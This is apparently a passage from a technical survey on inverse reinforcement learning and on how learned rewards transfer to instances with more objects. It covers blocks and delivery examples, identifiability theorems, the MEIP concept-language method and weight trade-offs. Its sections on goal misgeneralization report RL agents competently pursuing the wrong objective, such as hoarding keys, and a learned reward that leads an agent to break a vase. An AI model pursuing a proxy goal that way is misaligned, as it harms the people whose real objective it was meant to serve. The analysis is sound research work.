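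Limiting the depth of the tree makes such lists harder to represent. If tests can compare counts with fixed numbers, a tree of depth 2 can still represent the two-case list by checking whether there are at least five blocks and then whether at least five are clear if so, or at least four if not. A list with three sizes needs a deeper tree. The success at 15 blocks shows that RCSI did not usually choose such a list, even though it had seen only two sizes.

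Some short rewards also produce the expert's behavior at a second size. Let the reward be the sum of 0.95 if exactly four blocks are clear and 1 if no block is on another block, with γ = 0.9. With four blocks, both conditions hold in the same state, so the agent unstacks everything. With five blocks and four of them clear, waiting forever is worth 9.5, while moving the last stacked block is worth 0.95 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95, so the agent again does what the expert does. With six blocks and four of them clear, finishing takes two moves and is worth only 0.95 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.05. Waiting is still worth 9.5, so the agent stops with four towers.

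An expert who sometimes makes mistakes would provide evidence against this reward. In the five-block state with four clear blocks, waiting one step before finishing lowers the return by only 0.045 under this reward, but by 0.9 if the reward is 1 for "no block is on a block" and 0 otherwise. If experts make a mistake less often when it lowers the return more, how often they wait here distinguishes the two rewards, but Munzer and colleagues' expert is optimal and never waits.

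Which sizes the designer includes can matter more than how many. In the delivery task, suppose the expert wants either all the boxes in Paris or at least nine tenths of them, rounded up. Nine tenths of nine boxes is 8.1, which rounds up to nine, so the two objectives are equivalent for every order of up to nine boxes. Demonstrations at all nine of these sizes can't distinguish the objectives, but a single demonstration with ten boxes can if the expert stops once the objective is met.

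### Keys and chests

An instance can also have familiar numbers of objects in unfamiliar proportions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a game in which a mouse collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. They trained a neural network on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

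In the test mazes, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues describe its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent still acts competently in the new setting but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on.

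With k keys and c chests, the agent can open min(k, c) chests. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys equals the number of chests the agent can open. The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so the number of keys is double the number of chests it can open. Similarly, "four are clear" matches "none is on a block" only when there are four blocks.

Training on mazes of different sizes would not have removed this ambiguity if the ratio of keys to chests had stayed the same. A maze with 3 keys and 6 chests is smaller than one with 10 keys and 20 chests, but in both, every key opens a chest. Demonstrations of different sizes therefore have to vary the number of objects in each class independently. In the delivery domain, for example, doubling the boxes and the trucks together never shows what the expert does when trucks are scarce.

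The agent in this experiment received the true reward throughout training and learned a policy from it, so the experiment is not an example of IRL. Langosco and colleagues compare the failure to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, because in both cases the training situations do not distinguish between two objectives. They also note that the agent may have learned to value keys because keys are less sparse than opened chests, so the failure may be partly due to which objective is easier to learn.

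Goal misgeneralization also occurs when a task becomes longer. In Monster Gridworld, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains 1 point for each apple, loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, and can pick up shields. In longer tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### How many informative instances are enough

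Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often they ignored it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later found that other tasks need more, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong objective is also best for the right one. In their version of keys and chests, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing, and most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels,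 agents pursued the wrong objective until the share reached about 10%, compared with about 1% in a task with cheese on a dish.

Their first theorem explains why rare levels can have so little effect. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the wrong objective loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training may therefore stop at this policy if α ≤ ε, for example when 1% of the levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

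Relational IRL faces the same risk if the learner tolerates some errors, as a shallow regression tree does. If only two of a hundred demonstrations have five blocks, the tree may still use a rule that fits only the other ninety-eight.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this problem by selecting levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the right objective has high regret in distinguishing levels, so this selection trains the agent on those levels more often. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best policy on any distribution of the same levels. Their strongest version succeeded in all three test environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

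That version calculated the best possible reward exactly. When the program had to estimate it from the best result so far, one regret-based method did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training. High rewards are unlikely to occur by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the regret there. An IRL program has a more basic problem, because calculating regret requires the true reward, which is what it is meant to learn.

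### Identification from several environments

The theory of IRL describes exactly how much one environment leaves open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an expert who takes better actions more often but takes every action with some probability. Even if we know this expert's policy π exactly, we can choose any function v of the states and find exactly one reward that has v as its value function and π as its optimal policy:

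R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how random the expert is. The terms with v have the same form as reward shaping in RCSI. An instance with 501 states therefore leaves 501 numbers undetermined unless we restrict the reward in some way, for example by requiring it to depend only on the state.

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. Suppose one dispatcher works where loading is reliable and another where it often fails. Each has a separate value function, v¹ or v², but the formula above must give both the same reward. For every state s and action a, this means that

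[v¹(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v¹(s′)] − [v²(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v²(s′)] = λ log(π²(a | s) / π¹(a | s)).

Cao and colleagues show that if the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a program can check. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns, and the coefficient matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because the added constant remains undetermined.

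These theorems assume that both environments have the same states, but instances with different numbers of blocks have different states. No action leads from a four-block state to a five-block state, and Cao and colleagues point out that an expert's behaviour provides no information about the reward in states the expert cannot reach. If a reward can assign any number to any state, demonstrations with four and five blocks provide no information about the reward in six-block states.

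Features link instances of different sizes because their weights are the same at every size. Rolland and colleagues extend their condition to rewards that are weighted sums of given features, and find that fewer features make the reward easier to identify. But their theorem requires linearly independent features, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. On four-block instances, "four blocks are clear" and "no block is on another" are the same feature, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all produce the same reward. Adding five-block instances makes the two features independent, which is how a mixture of sizes helps in this theory.

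Some features of the reward remain undetermined however many sizes we add. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward if some part of the state, such as the weather or customer demand, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. The number of boxes in an instance is another such variable, since it never changes in standard planning. If the reward includes five points for every box that exists, delivered or not, the agent gets the same bonus whatever it does, so the expert behaves the same way with or without the bonus.

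This does not matter for an agent that only has to deliver the boxes in front of it. Rolland and colleagues likewise show that a reward can lead to the right behaviour in a new environment without being fully identified. But the size of the bonus matters when the haulier has to choose between a customer with 3 boxes and one with 50, because it adds 15 points for the first and 250 for the second. Demonstrations within each order cannot determine the bonus, but a demonstration of the haulier choosing between orders can provide evidence about it, because the number of boxes then depends on an action.

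### Short formulas, chosen instances and questions

Xie and colleagues build a preference for short formulas into their learner. This works well against rewards that list a separate case for each size, because those lists grow with every size in the training data. It works less well for choosing between "four blocks are clear" and "no block is on a block". In RCSI's language, the first needs one atom and a number and the second needs two atoms, so which is shorter depends on how much length the designer assigns to a number. Assigning more length to larger numbers would favour the second formula, which is the right reward here, but would also make it harder to learn from an expert who wants exactly four towers. A preference for short formulas is therefore most useful when the demonstrations cover several sizes, because the wrong rewards that still fit them tend to be longer.

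The designer can also choose the next demonstration so that it eliminates as many candidates as possible. Amin and Singh propose a greedy method that calculates, for each available environment, how much the expert's response would shrink the set of possible rewards in the worst case, then picks the environment with the largest reduction. The table applies this idea to four delivery objectives, showing how many boxes each one requires, with fractions rounded up, and how many candidates could remain after one demonstration by an expert who stops when satisfied.

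| Boxes | All | Nine tenths | Four fifths | At least three | Candidates left, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The greedy method picks ten boxes, and one demonstration is enough. In general, Amin and Singh prove that about n ln(V/ε) demonstrations are enough for the greedy method to come within ε of what the best strategy can guarantee with n, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume of possible rewards. For example, if V/ε is 100, about 23 greedily chosen demonstrations are enough to come within ε of what the best strategy can guarantee with five.

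They get a stronger result when the experimenter can change the effects of actions at will. With d states, the number of environments needed to find every state's reward to within ε, after rescaling, grows only as log(d/ε). The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst, then has it choose between each remaining state and a gamble over those two. For 501 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes roughly 25 environments. But a designer can rarely rearrange a warehouse so freely, and the result again assumes a fixed set of states.

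Asking the user is often easier than arranging a demonstration. One answer to "If there are five blocks, should the agent stop when four are clear?" is enough to distinguish the two "unstack" rewards. The same goes for "If there are ten boxes, are nine enough?" Questions can also cover instances that would be hard to demonstrate, such as an order for fifty boxes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and can ask an expert for the right action, at a penalty, so the question can wait until the large order arrives.

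A question is useful only if the program already has a candidate reward for each possible answer. If RCSI has found only "four blocks are clear", it has no second candidate to compare it with and no basis for asking about five blocks. It would have to keep several rewards that fit the data, instead of returning a single tree, and look for a size at which they lead to different actions. The user's answer would also apply only to the size in the question, since people's preferences can change with size.

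## Learning a utility in a concept language

Xie and colleagues proposed maximum entropy inverse planning (MEIP) in 2020 to learn a lifted utility, one that applies to any number of objects, from demonstrations. Unlike RCSI, MEIP takes its features from a modified concept language, starting with the simplest, and scores a plan by the order in which its states occur. Xie and colleagues knew of no earlier probabilistic model that learned a utility that was both lifted and sensitive to order. RCSI's rewards are lifted but ignore order, and other work had learned rules about order that were not lifted.

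### The grammar

Xie and colleagues use "concept" to mean a formula with a numerical value in every state, such as the number of boxes in Paris. Such a formula is a feature, whereas a concept in Martín and Geffner's language is a class of objects. A program builds a feature by starting with the symbol C and applying the replacement rules below until only quantifiers, aggregators, predicates and functions remain.

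| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| C, a feature | Q V; A V; a predicate or function applied to other features |
| Q, a quantifier | ∀ (all); ∃ (some); # (the number of) |
| A, an aggregator | max; min; avg |
| V, a set of values | P D or F D: the values of a predicate P or a function F for the objects in D |
| D, the objects to range over | ext(P), all objects for which P is true; U, all objects |
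| P, a predicate | a primitive predicate; ¬P; P ∧ P; P with its arguments swapped; the transitive closure of P |

Suppose the delivery domain has a predicate Delivered, which is true of anything that has reached its destination, and a function Distance, which gives a box's distance from its destination in kilometres. Here are two derivations, with the last step of the longer one combining several rules:

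- Number of delivered boxes: C → Q V → # V → # P D → # Delivered D → # Delivered ext(Box)
- Longest remaining distance: C → A V → max V → max F D → max Distance D → max Distance ext(Box ∧ ¬Delivered)

If five boxes are 0, 0, 100, 250 and 400 kilometres from their destinations, the number of delivered boxes is 2 and the longest remaining distance is 400. Both formulas stay the same for fifty boxes. The longest remaining distance needs a default value once every box has arrived, because the class of undelivered boxes is then empty.

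Changing one symbol in the first derivation, from # to ∀, ∃ or avg, replaces the count with "all delivered", "some delivered" or the share delivered, respectively.

Xie and colleagues built their utility on a sum, so they added the rule that applies a predicate or function to other features. Suppose a customer wants flour and yeast only if both arrive. A feature that combines the two can express this preference, which a sum of separate terms for flour and yeast cannot.

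### Ranking the states of a plan

MEIP learns a ranking function g that scores each state. The score is a sum with one term per feature, and each term is a piecewise linear function of that feature's value. If a feature counts the pieces of clay someone has taken, its term might rise up to four pieces and then fall. The grammar has no symbol for "exactly four", so the learned weights have to encode the number.

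In a good plan, later states should score higher than earlier ones. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how consistently they do. For a plan with m states,

τ = 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ d(sⱼ, sₖ),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which sⱼ comes before sₖ. The value of d is 1 if the later state scores higher, −1 if it scores lower and 0 if the two scores are equal. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so τ lies between −1 and 1.

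Take a plan with four states that score 0, 2, 1 and 3.

| Pair of states | Scores | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 3 | 1 |

Five pairs are in order and one is not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If states 2 and 3 had equal scores, τ would be 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The correlation can also be split into a reward for each step. In this plan, a state earns 1/6 for every earlier state it outranks and loses 1/6 for every earlier state that outranks it. States 2, 3 and 4 earn 1/6, 0 and 3/6, which add up to 0.67. State 3 earns 0 because it outranks state 1 but is outranked by state 2. This reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on earlier states as well as the present one. Xie and colleagues print one version of the formula with the sign reversed, which would reward an agent for moving to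 worse states.

Because τ compares all pairs of states, it favours features that change gradually. Suppose an expert delivers n boxes one at a time, and consider only the starting state and the states after each delivery. If g is the number of delivered boxes, τ is 1. If g is 1 when all boxes have arrived and 0 before that, only the last state outranks any other, so τ is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three boxes and about 0.04 for fifty. The count therefore fits the demonstrations better even if the expert cares only about complete orders. If g only records whether all boxes have arrived, a perfect plan also has a lower utility when there are more boxes.

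### Fitting the weights

Many distributions over plans have the same average correlation as the demonstrations. MEIP chooses the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means the one that is most spread out. It has the form

P(ζ) ∝ P₀(ζ) exp(λ τ(ζ)),

where ζ is a plan, P₀(ζ) accounts for the transition probabilities, and λ sets how strongly the distribution favours well-ordered plans. With λ = 3 and equal transition probabilities, a perfectly ordered plan is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plan above with one pair out of order.

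MEIP takes this principle from maximum-entropy IRL, which Xie and colleagues also use as their baseline. Maximum-entropy IRL matches a different statistic, the expert's feature expectations (Gammelli et al.), which are the average totals of each feature along a plan.

Xie and colleagues then drop λ from the formula, on the grounds that the weights in g make it redundant. For a correlation built from signs this is not strictly true, because doubling every weight leaves every sign unchanged. With λ fixed at 1, a perfectly ordered plan is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a fully reversed one. The program does not calculate these probabilities directly, however. It samples plans with a tree search, in a loop:

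1. Monte Carlo tree search tries out many sequences of actions in a simulator and returns more often to the promising ones. This gives an estimated value for each branch under the current weights.
2. The program samples a few plans, favouring branches with high values.
3. It updates the weights to raise the correlation of the demonstrations and lower that of the sampled plans.
4. It repeats these steps until the utility stops changing.

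Step 3 needs a substitute for τ, which jumps whenever two states swap ranks and so gives no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues train a classifier on pairs of states. Within a demonstration, the later state should score at least 1 higher than the earlier one. Within a sampled plan, the later state should score no higher than the earlier one, and demonstrated states should score at least as high as sampled ones. Training penalizes violations but allows some. Once the sampled plans resemble the demonstrations, the requirements conflict and the weights settle.

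The same tree search later finds plans in new instances. It requires a simulator and discrete states. MEIP also has to replan whenever the weights change, which RCSI avoids.

### Adding features, simplest first

The loop above takes the features as given. An outer loop chooses them, using a prior that favours simple formulas. Xie and colleagues measure complexity by the number of primitive predicates and functions in a formula. The program sorts the candidates into levels and discards any whose value never changes between the states it compares. It then starts with the simplest level:

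1. For each remaining candidate, the program fits the weights with that candidate added.
2. It measures the gap between the average correlation of the demonstrations and that of the plans it generates.
3. It keeps the candidate with the largest gap, as long as the improvement exceeds a threshold.
4. When no candidate at this level helps enough, it moves to the next level.

A complex feature replaces any overlapping simpler ones that the program has already chosen. The program can keep only one of a set of features that differ only in their quantifier or aggregator, so it can keep the count of delivered boxes or "all delivered", but not both.

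In Bayesian terms, the program searches for features and weights that are probable given the demonstrations, with a prior P(C) that is lower for more complex features. Xie and colleagues assume that a difference in complexity always outweighs a difference in fit, so the program can finish one level before it starts the next. The greedy search avoids testing every combination of features, but it can miss two features that improve the fit only when both are added. It is also slow because it runs the whole inner loop for every candidate at every step.

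How this prior affects size transfer depends on which formulas compete. When all the boxes in the demonstrations are red, the prior correctly favours "every box" over "every red box", which has one more predicate. But it also favours formulas that range over all objects rather than one class. If boxes are the only deliverable objects in the demonstrations, the program selects # Delivered U over # Delivered ext(Box), and the agent then earns credit for delivering lamps too.

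The prior does not favor one quantifier over another, because "all boxes delivered" and "the number of boxes delivered" contain the same predicates and are therefore equally complex. If every demonstration has five boxes, the count can express "exactly five" through its weights, which in those demonstrations is the same condition as "all". The same kind of ambiguity made "unstack" fail, and the complexity measure does not help resolve it here.

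The program discards features that stay constant during a plan, such as the total number of boxes. It can therefore learn an objective that depends on this total, such as "all boxes up to ten, but nine tenths of a larger order", only through a more complex formula that combines the total with something that changes.

### The ritual

Xie and colleagues used an imaginary ritual to test transfer to a new number of objects. A newcomer called Alex watches a chief go through three stages, each with five torches, five bamboos and five pieces of clay. In each stage, the chief chooses one type of object and takes some number of them.

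| Stage | What the chief takes | Intended feature | With six of each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five torches | ∀ | All six torches |
| 2 | One or three bamboos | ∃ | At least one bamboo |
| 3 | Four pieces of clay | # | Four pieces of clay |

Each simple feature in this experiment combines the predicate "picked" with one of three quantifiers, one of three object types and one of three stages, which gives 27 candidates. The program could also combine these features into more complex formulas. Each tree search ran for 3,000 iterations, and the program sampled five plans at a time.

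MEIP and the maximum-entropy baseline both received the concept language and found the intended features. Xie and colleagues report that these features let both methods apply what they had learned with five objects of each type to cases with six.

The methods differed in how they ordered the stages. When the simulator forced agents to visit the stages in the chief's order, both methods achieved a correlation of 1 with that order. When agents could visit the stages in any order, only MEIP kept to the chief's order, with an average correlation of 96.03% over plans from 20 runs of the tree search. If this percentage is a correlation over the three stages, between about 2% and 6% of the plans departed from the chief's order, since swapping two neighbouring stages lowers the correlation to 1/3 and reversing all three lowers it to −1.

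Both methods used the same language and both handled the sixth object, so the transfer to a different number of objects came from the language. The methods differ in that MEIP fits a correlation instead of feature totals, so this must be why it can keep the order.

How well that explanation works depends on what a state records. If a state records only what the chief took in the current stage, every order of the stages gives the same feature totals, so the baseline cannot distinguish them. MEIP can, by scoring torches below bamboo and bamboo below clay.

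Now suppose a state also includes everything taken earlier. Each feature then stays true once the chief has satisfied it, so after the three stages the totals are 3 for torches, 2 for bamboo and 1 for clay. Any other order gives different totals, so a baseline that matched the chief's totals exactly would keep the chief's order. But if MEIP's ranking function only adds the three features with positive weights, its score rises at every stage in any order. To favor the chief's order, it would need a combined feature, such as "clay taken but no bamboo", with a negative weight.

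Xie and colleagues define "picked" by what the chief carries, which suggests that earlier objects still count as picked. But their results fit better with states that record only the current stage, unless MEIP found a combined feature. The order may therefore have come from the state description or the more complex formulas as well as the objective.

### From five objects to six

The six-object test adds only one object to the number used in training, but it does distinguish some rules that fit the demonstrations equally well. The chief's behaviour fits "exactly five torches" as well as "all torches", "an odd number of bamboos" as well as "some bamboo", and "all but one piece of clay" as well as "four pieces". With six objects, "exactly five torches" leaves a torch behind, and "all but one piece" requires five pieces of clay instead of four.

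The program may have succeeded partly because it could consider few alternatives. The natural way to write "all but one piece of clay" is to count the pieces that the chief has not picked, which requires a negation. The simple features in the ritual contain no negation, so this rule was not among the 27 candidates. "Exactly five torches" was available through the count and is as complex as "all torches". The program must have chosen "all" because of how the two features fitted the sampled plans or how it broke a tie. Demonstrations with five torches in some instances and seven in others would have ruled out "exactly five" directly.

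The larger instance also does not require longer plans. Taking six torches is one choice, just as taking five is, so every plan still has three stages. The test therefore does not address the difficulty with τ in the one-box-at-a-time example, where a plan has more states when there are more boxes. The number of possible plans grows by only about 59%. If each stage involves choosing one of three types and an amount from zero to five, and the stages can come in any order, there are 6 × 18³ = 34,992 plans. With six objects of each type, there are 55,566.

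Two other tests do not vary the number of objects of a fixed class in a controlled way. In a cloth-folding simulator, MEIP learned from 15 human demonstrations and then folded unseen clothes with different numbers of edges, but Xie and colleagues report only qualitative results. In a small MDP, an agent should reach a goal without first entering a bad state. Both methods behaved perfectly when the correct action led to a bad state with probability 0.1, as in training, but only MEIP did when that probability rose to 0.3.

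The folding test is closer to a practical task, but it relied more on knowledge the researchers supplied. They gave the program ten predicates and functions for the clothes, including "parallel", "edge length" and a feature for the neck. They also assumed perfect perception of the clothes and known effects for every fold. Since there were too many possible folds to search, they fitted a probability distribution that favoured folds similar to the demonstrated ones. The agent may therefore have folded new clothes well partly by imitating the demonstrators' actions, and the results do not separate this from the effect of the learned utility.

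Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem a strong assumption that the predicates and action model are given, and they suggest combining the method with neural networks that need weaker assumptions. Such assumptions were common in earlier IRL research, including the work of Munzer and colleagues. With these assumptions, though, the experiments test whether a program can choose the right formula from suitable parts, not whether it can find the parts.

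### Later work

Counting features have more support outside this experiment. According to *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022), researchers first used counts of objects with a given property to analyse loops in generalized plans, and later found these counts useful for learning policies, search heuristics and action-value functions. These uses make # a reasonable part of the grammar, but they are not evidence that a program can recover the right quantifier from an expert's behaviour.

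No independent test of MEIP appears to exist. Some later research addresses parts of the problem without a concept language. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a utility that represents how willing a demonstrator is to take risks. MEIP's correlation, like any ordering of states, leaves this out. They find that demonstrations only partly determine this utility, and that demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity.

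Like MEIP, *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies the role of order. It trains neural networks to draw cubic curves one step at a time. A policy that could use the last four points learned to draw the curves, while one that could use only the current point failed. The task has no classes of objects, so it provides no evidence about transfer to different numbers of objects.

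Learning from order had a drawback in the experiment. When Qin and colleagues used the learned values to plan a path to a goal, the agent passed through unnecessary states, as the demonstrations had. A hand-designed Markovian reward gave the shortest paths. Qin and colleagues compare the agent's unnecessary steps to over-imitation in children, who copy steps they can see are not needed.

MEIP could make the same mistake. Suppose a dispatcher always drives from London to Paris through Lille because that is the only open road. If a direct road opens, an agent that has learned to value the sequence may still go through Lille. The chief's order in the ritual is ambiguous in the same way, because it could reflect a custom or just the layout of the stages. Xie and colleagues intended it as a custom, so they count keeping the order as a success. They also tested a version where the learners' simulator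 allowed any order during training, and the contrast between the methods remained. But this shows only what the learner could do. To find out whether the chief cares about the order, the learner would need demonstrations in which the chief was free to choose another.

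## How learned weights change their meaning as objects are added

A learner can find exactly the right concepts and still produce a reward that fails when the number of objects changes. The weights on those concepts determine how much of one thing the agent will give up for another, and a trade-off that works for five boxes may not work for fifty.

### A vase on the shortcut

Suppose the road to Paris has a shortcut on which the truck always breaks a vase. The agent has learned the following reward, which it receives once, at the end:

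R = k − 10v,

where k is the number of delivered boxes and v is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact. With five boxes, the shortcut can add at most 5 points, which never makes up for the 10 it costs. With fifty boxes, a shortcut that gets twenty more of them to Paris before the deadline adds 20 points and costs 10, so the agent breaks the vase.

A haulier who would happily replace the vase out of the profit on ten boxes wants this trade, but one who inherited the vase from her grandmother does not. Demonstrations with five boxes cannot distinguish the two, because any penalty above 5 keeps the vase intact. Penalties of 6, 10 and 1,000 all fit. With fifty boxes, seven extra boxes outweigh a penalty of 6 and eleven outweigh a penalty of 10, but even all fifty cannot outweigh a penalty of 1,000. The expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty is above 5, and the value of 10 comes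 from how the learning program chooses among weights that fit.

Replacing the count with the average produces the opposite distortion. Dividing the reward by 5 gives k/5 − 2v, which is the same objective for five boxes, and the version for n boxes is

R = k/n − 2v.

The average can never rise by more than 1, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 2, so no number of boxes can justify breaking it. With fifty boxes, the shortcut's twenty extra deliveries add only 0.4. The vase is therefore worth twice as many boxes as the order contains, which is ten in the small order and a hundred in the large one. This suits the owner of the heirloom, but the other haulier loses twenty deliveries to save a vase she values at ten.

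The distortion also appears when the trade-off matters at the small size. Suppose a vase is worth three boxes in a scene with five. The penalty for breaking it is 3 if the reward counts boxes and 0.6 if it averages over them. With fifty boxes, the agent that learned the count still breaks the vase to gain four extra boxes, while the agent that learned the average does so only for thirty-one or more.

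The exchange rate also depends on which other classes grow. Suppose the large order passes ten vases instead of one, and the reward averages over vases as well as boxes. Breaking one vase then lowers the reward by 2/10 = 0.2, which is the value of ten of the fifty boxes, so a vase is worth ten boxes, as in the small order. Averages keep the exchange rate fixed if both classes grow in proportion, while counts keep it fixed however the classes grow.

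### The same weight in a model of the expert

Weights have a second role in maximum-entropy IRL, the baseline method in Xie and colleagues' ritual experiment. There they also describe how reliably the expert behaves. If actions have certain effects, the learner assumes that the expert follows plan ζ with probability

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) is the plan's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

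What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the reward is 3 for each delivered box, and that exactly one plan leads to each combination of delivered and undelivered boxes. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the model treats the boxes as independent. Each one arrives with probability

e³ / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.953.

The probability that every box arrives is 0.953⁵ ≈ 0.78 for an order of five boxes and 0.953⁵⁰ ≈ 0.09 for an order of fifty. The weight and the treatment of each box are the same in both cases, but the model predicts that the expert will usually complete the small order and almost never complete the large one.

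Other reward terms can match the first at five boxes and still behave quite differently at fifty. The table compares three.

| Reward | One given box arrives, of 5 | All 5 arrive | One given box arrives, of 50 | All 50 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per delivered box | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 15 times the share delivered | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.57 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 4.7 if all arrive, otherwise 0 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 | about 10⁻¹³ |

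The average is worse than the count here, because with fifty boxes each one contributes only 0.3 to the reward, and the model predicts that the expert will leave almost half of them behind. The "all" reward fails because only one of the 2⁵⁰ combinations earns it. A weight of 4.7 makes that combination about 110 times as likely as any other, which is far too little against so many alternatives. Keeping the probability of a complete order at 0.78 would require a weight of about 36.

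An agent that maximises the first reward still delivers every box, because each box adds 3 points whatever the order size. The probabilities matter when an agent imitates the expert by sampling from this model, and also during learning. Suppose a dispatcher completes 78% of her orders whatever their size. A learner trained on orders of five boxes fits a weight of 3 per box, while one trained on orders of fifty fits about 5.3. If she breaks a vase equally rarely at both sizes, and independently of the boxes, both learners might fit a weight of −10 for the vase. The first learner's weights then imply that a vase is worth 3.3 boxes to her, and the second's imply that it is worth 1.9.

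### Markov logic and projectivity

The distribution over plans has the same form as a Markov logic network, the kind of model to which Nath and Domingos added utilities. Such a network gives a state x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) ),

where nᵢ again counts the true groundings of formula i and wᵢ is its weight. The independent boxes are a network with one formula, "b is delivered", and a weight of 3. Researchers who use these networks have known for years that predictions can shift when the number of objects, which they call the domain size, differs from that in the training data.

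The formula Damaged(b) → Complains means "if a box is damaged, the customer complains". If its weight is 1, each damaged box adds 1 to the log-odds of a complaint, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a complaint to the probability of none. When two of five boxes are damaged, the log-odds are 2 and the customer complains with probability 0.88. When twenty of fifty are damaged, the share is the same, but the log-odds are 20 and the probability of no complaint is only about two in a billion.

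Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, describe what it would take to avoid such shifts. Let Q⁽ⁿ⁾ be a model's distribution over the possible states of n objects. The model is projective if renaming objects never changes a probability and, for every m < n,

Q⁽ⁿ⁾ restricted to m of the objects = Q⁽ᵐ⁾.

The model's predictions about a group of objects must not depend on how many other objects exist. In their example, learning that Facebook has gained another 1,000 users should not change predictions about a group of 100 members, unless we know something specific about the new users.

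The model with 3 points per box is projective. Among fifty boxes, any given five all arrive with probability 0.78, the same as if they were the only boxes. The probability of a complete order still falls to 0.09, because "all" now covers fifty boxes. Projectivity therefore does not keep quantified statements equally likely as boxes are added. The "all" reward is not projective even for individual boxes, since adding a sixth box lowers the chance that the first five all arrive from 0.78 to 0.64.

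For a reward model, projectivity would require that predictions about how the expert treats some objects do not depend on which others are present. The count with the vase penalty violates this requirement because it predicts that the vase survives when there are five boxes but not when there are fifty. However, a reward that met the requirement could not represent a haulier who would sacrifice a vase for a large enough order. The requirement is also too strict when objects compete. If the truck has room for only five boxes, a given box should be less likely to arrive when there are forty-five others.

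Few formulas guarantee projectivity. Jaeger and Schulte prove that a Markov logic network is projective if all the atoms in each formula contain the same variables. Delivered(b) meets this condition, but Damaged(b) → Complains does not, because only one of its atoms contains b. Jaeger and Schulte leave open whether the permitted formulas include more natural and useful models than their own somewhat artificial example.

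They also define a weaker property, structural projectivity, which lets the parameters change with the number of objects. For every parameter setting at size n, there must be some setting at size m that gives the same predictions about m objects. A random network in which each possible link exists with probability θ/n has this property, since changing the parameter to θm/n at size m keeps the link probability at θ/n.

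For some Markov logic networks, no change to the weights can compensate for a change in the number of objects. Jaeger and Schulte give an example with the formula a(x) ∧ e(x, y), "x has property a and is linked to y", and a positive weight w. If there are only two objects, with no links between them or to themselves, the formula is false whether or not the first object has property a, so the probability that it has the property is ½ for every w. If a third object exists, the first may be linked to it, and this raises the probability to about 0.65 when w = 1, which no weight can produce with only two objects.

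### Dividing weights by the number of connections

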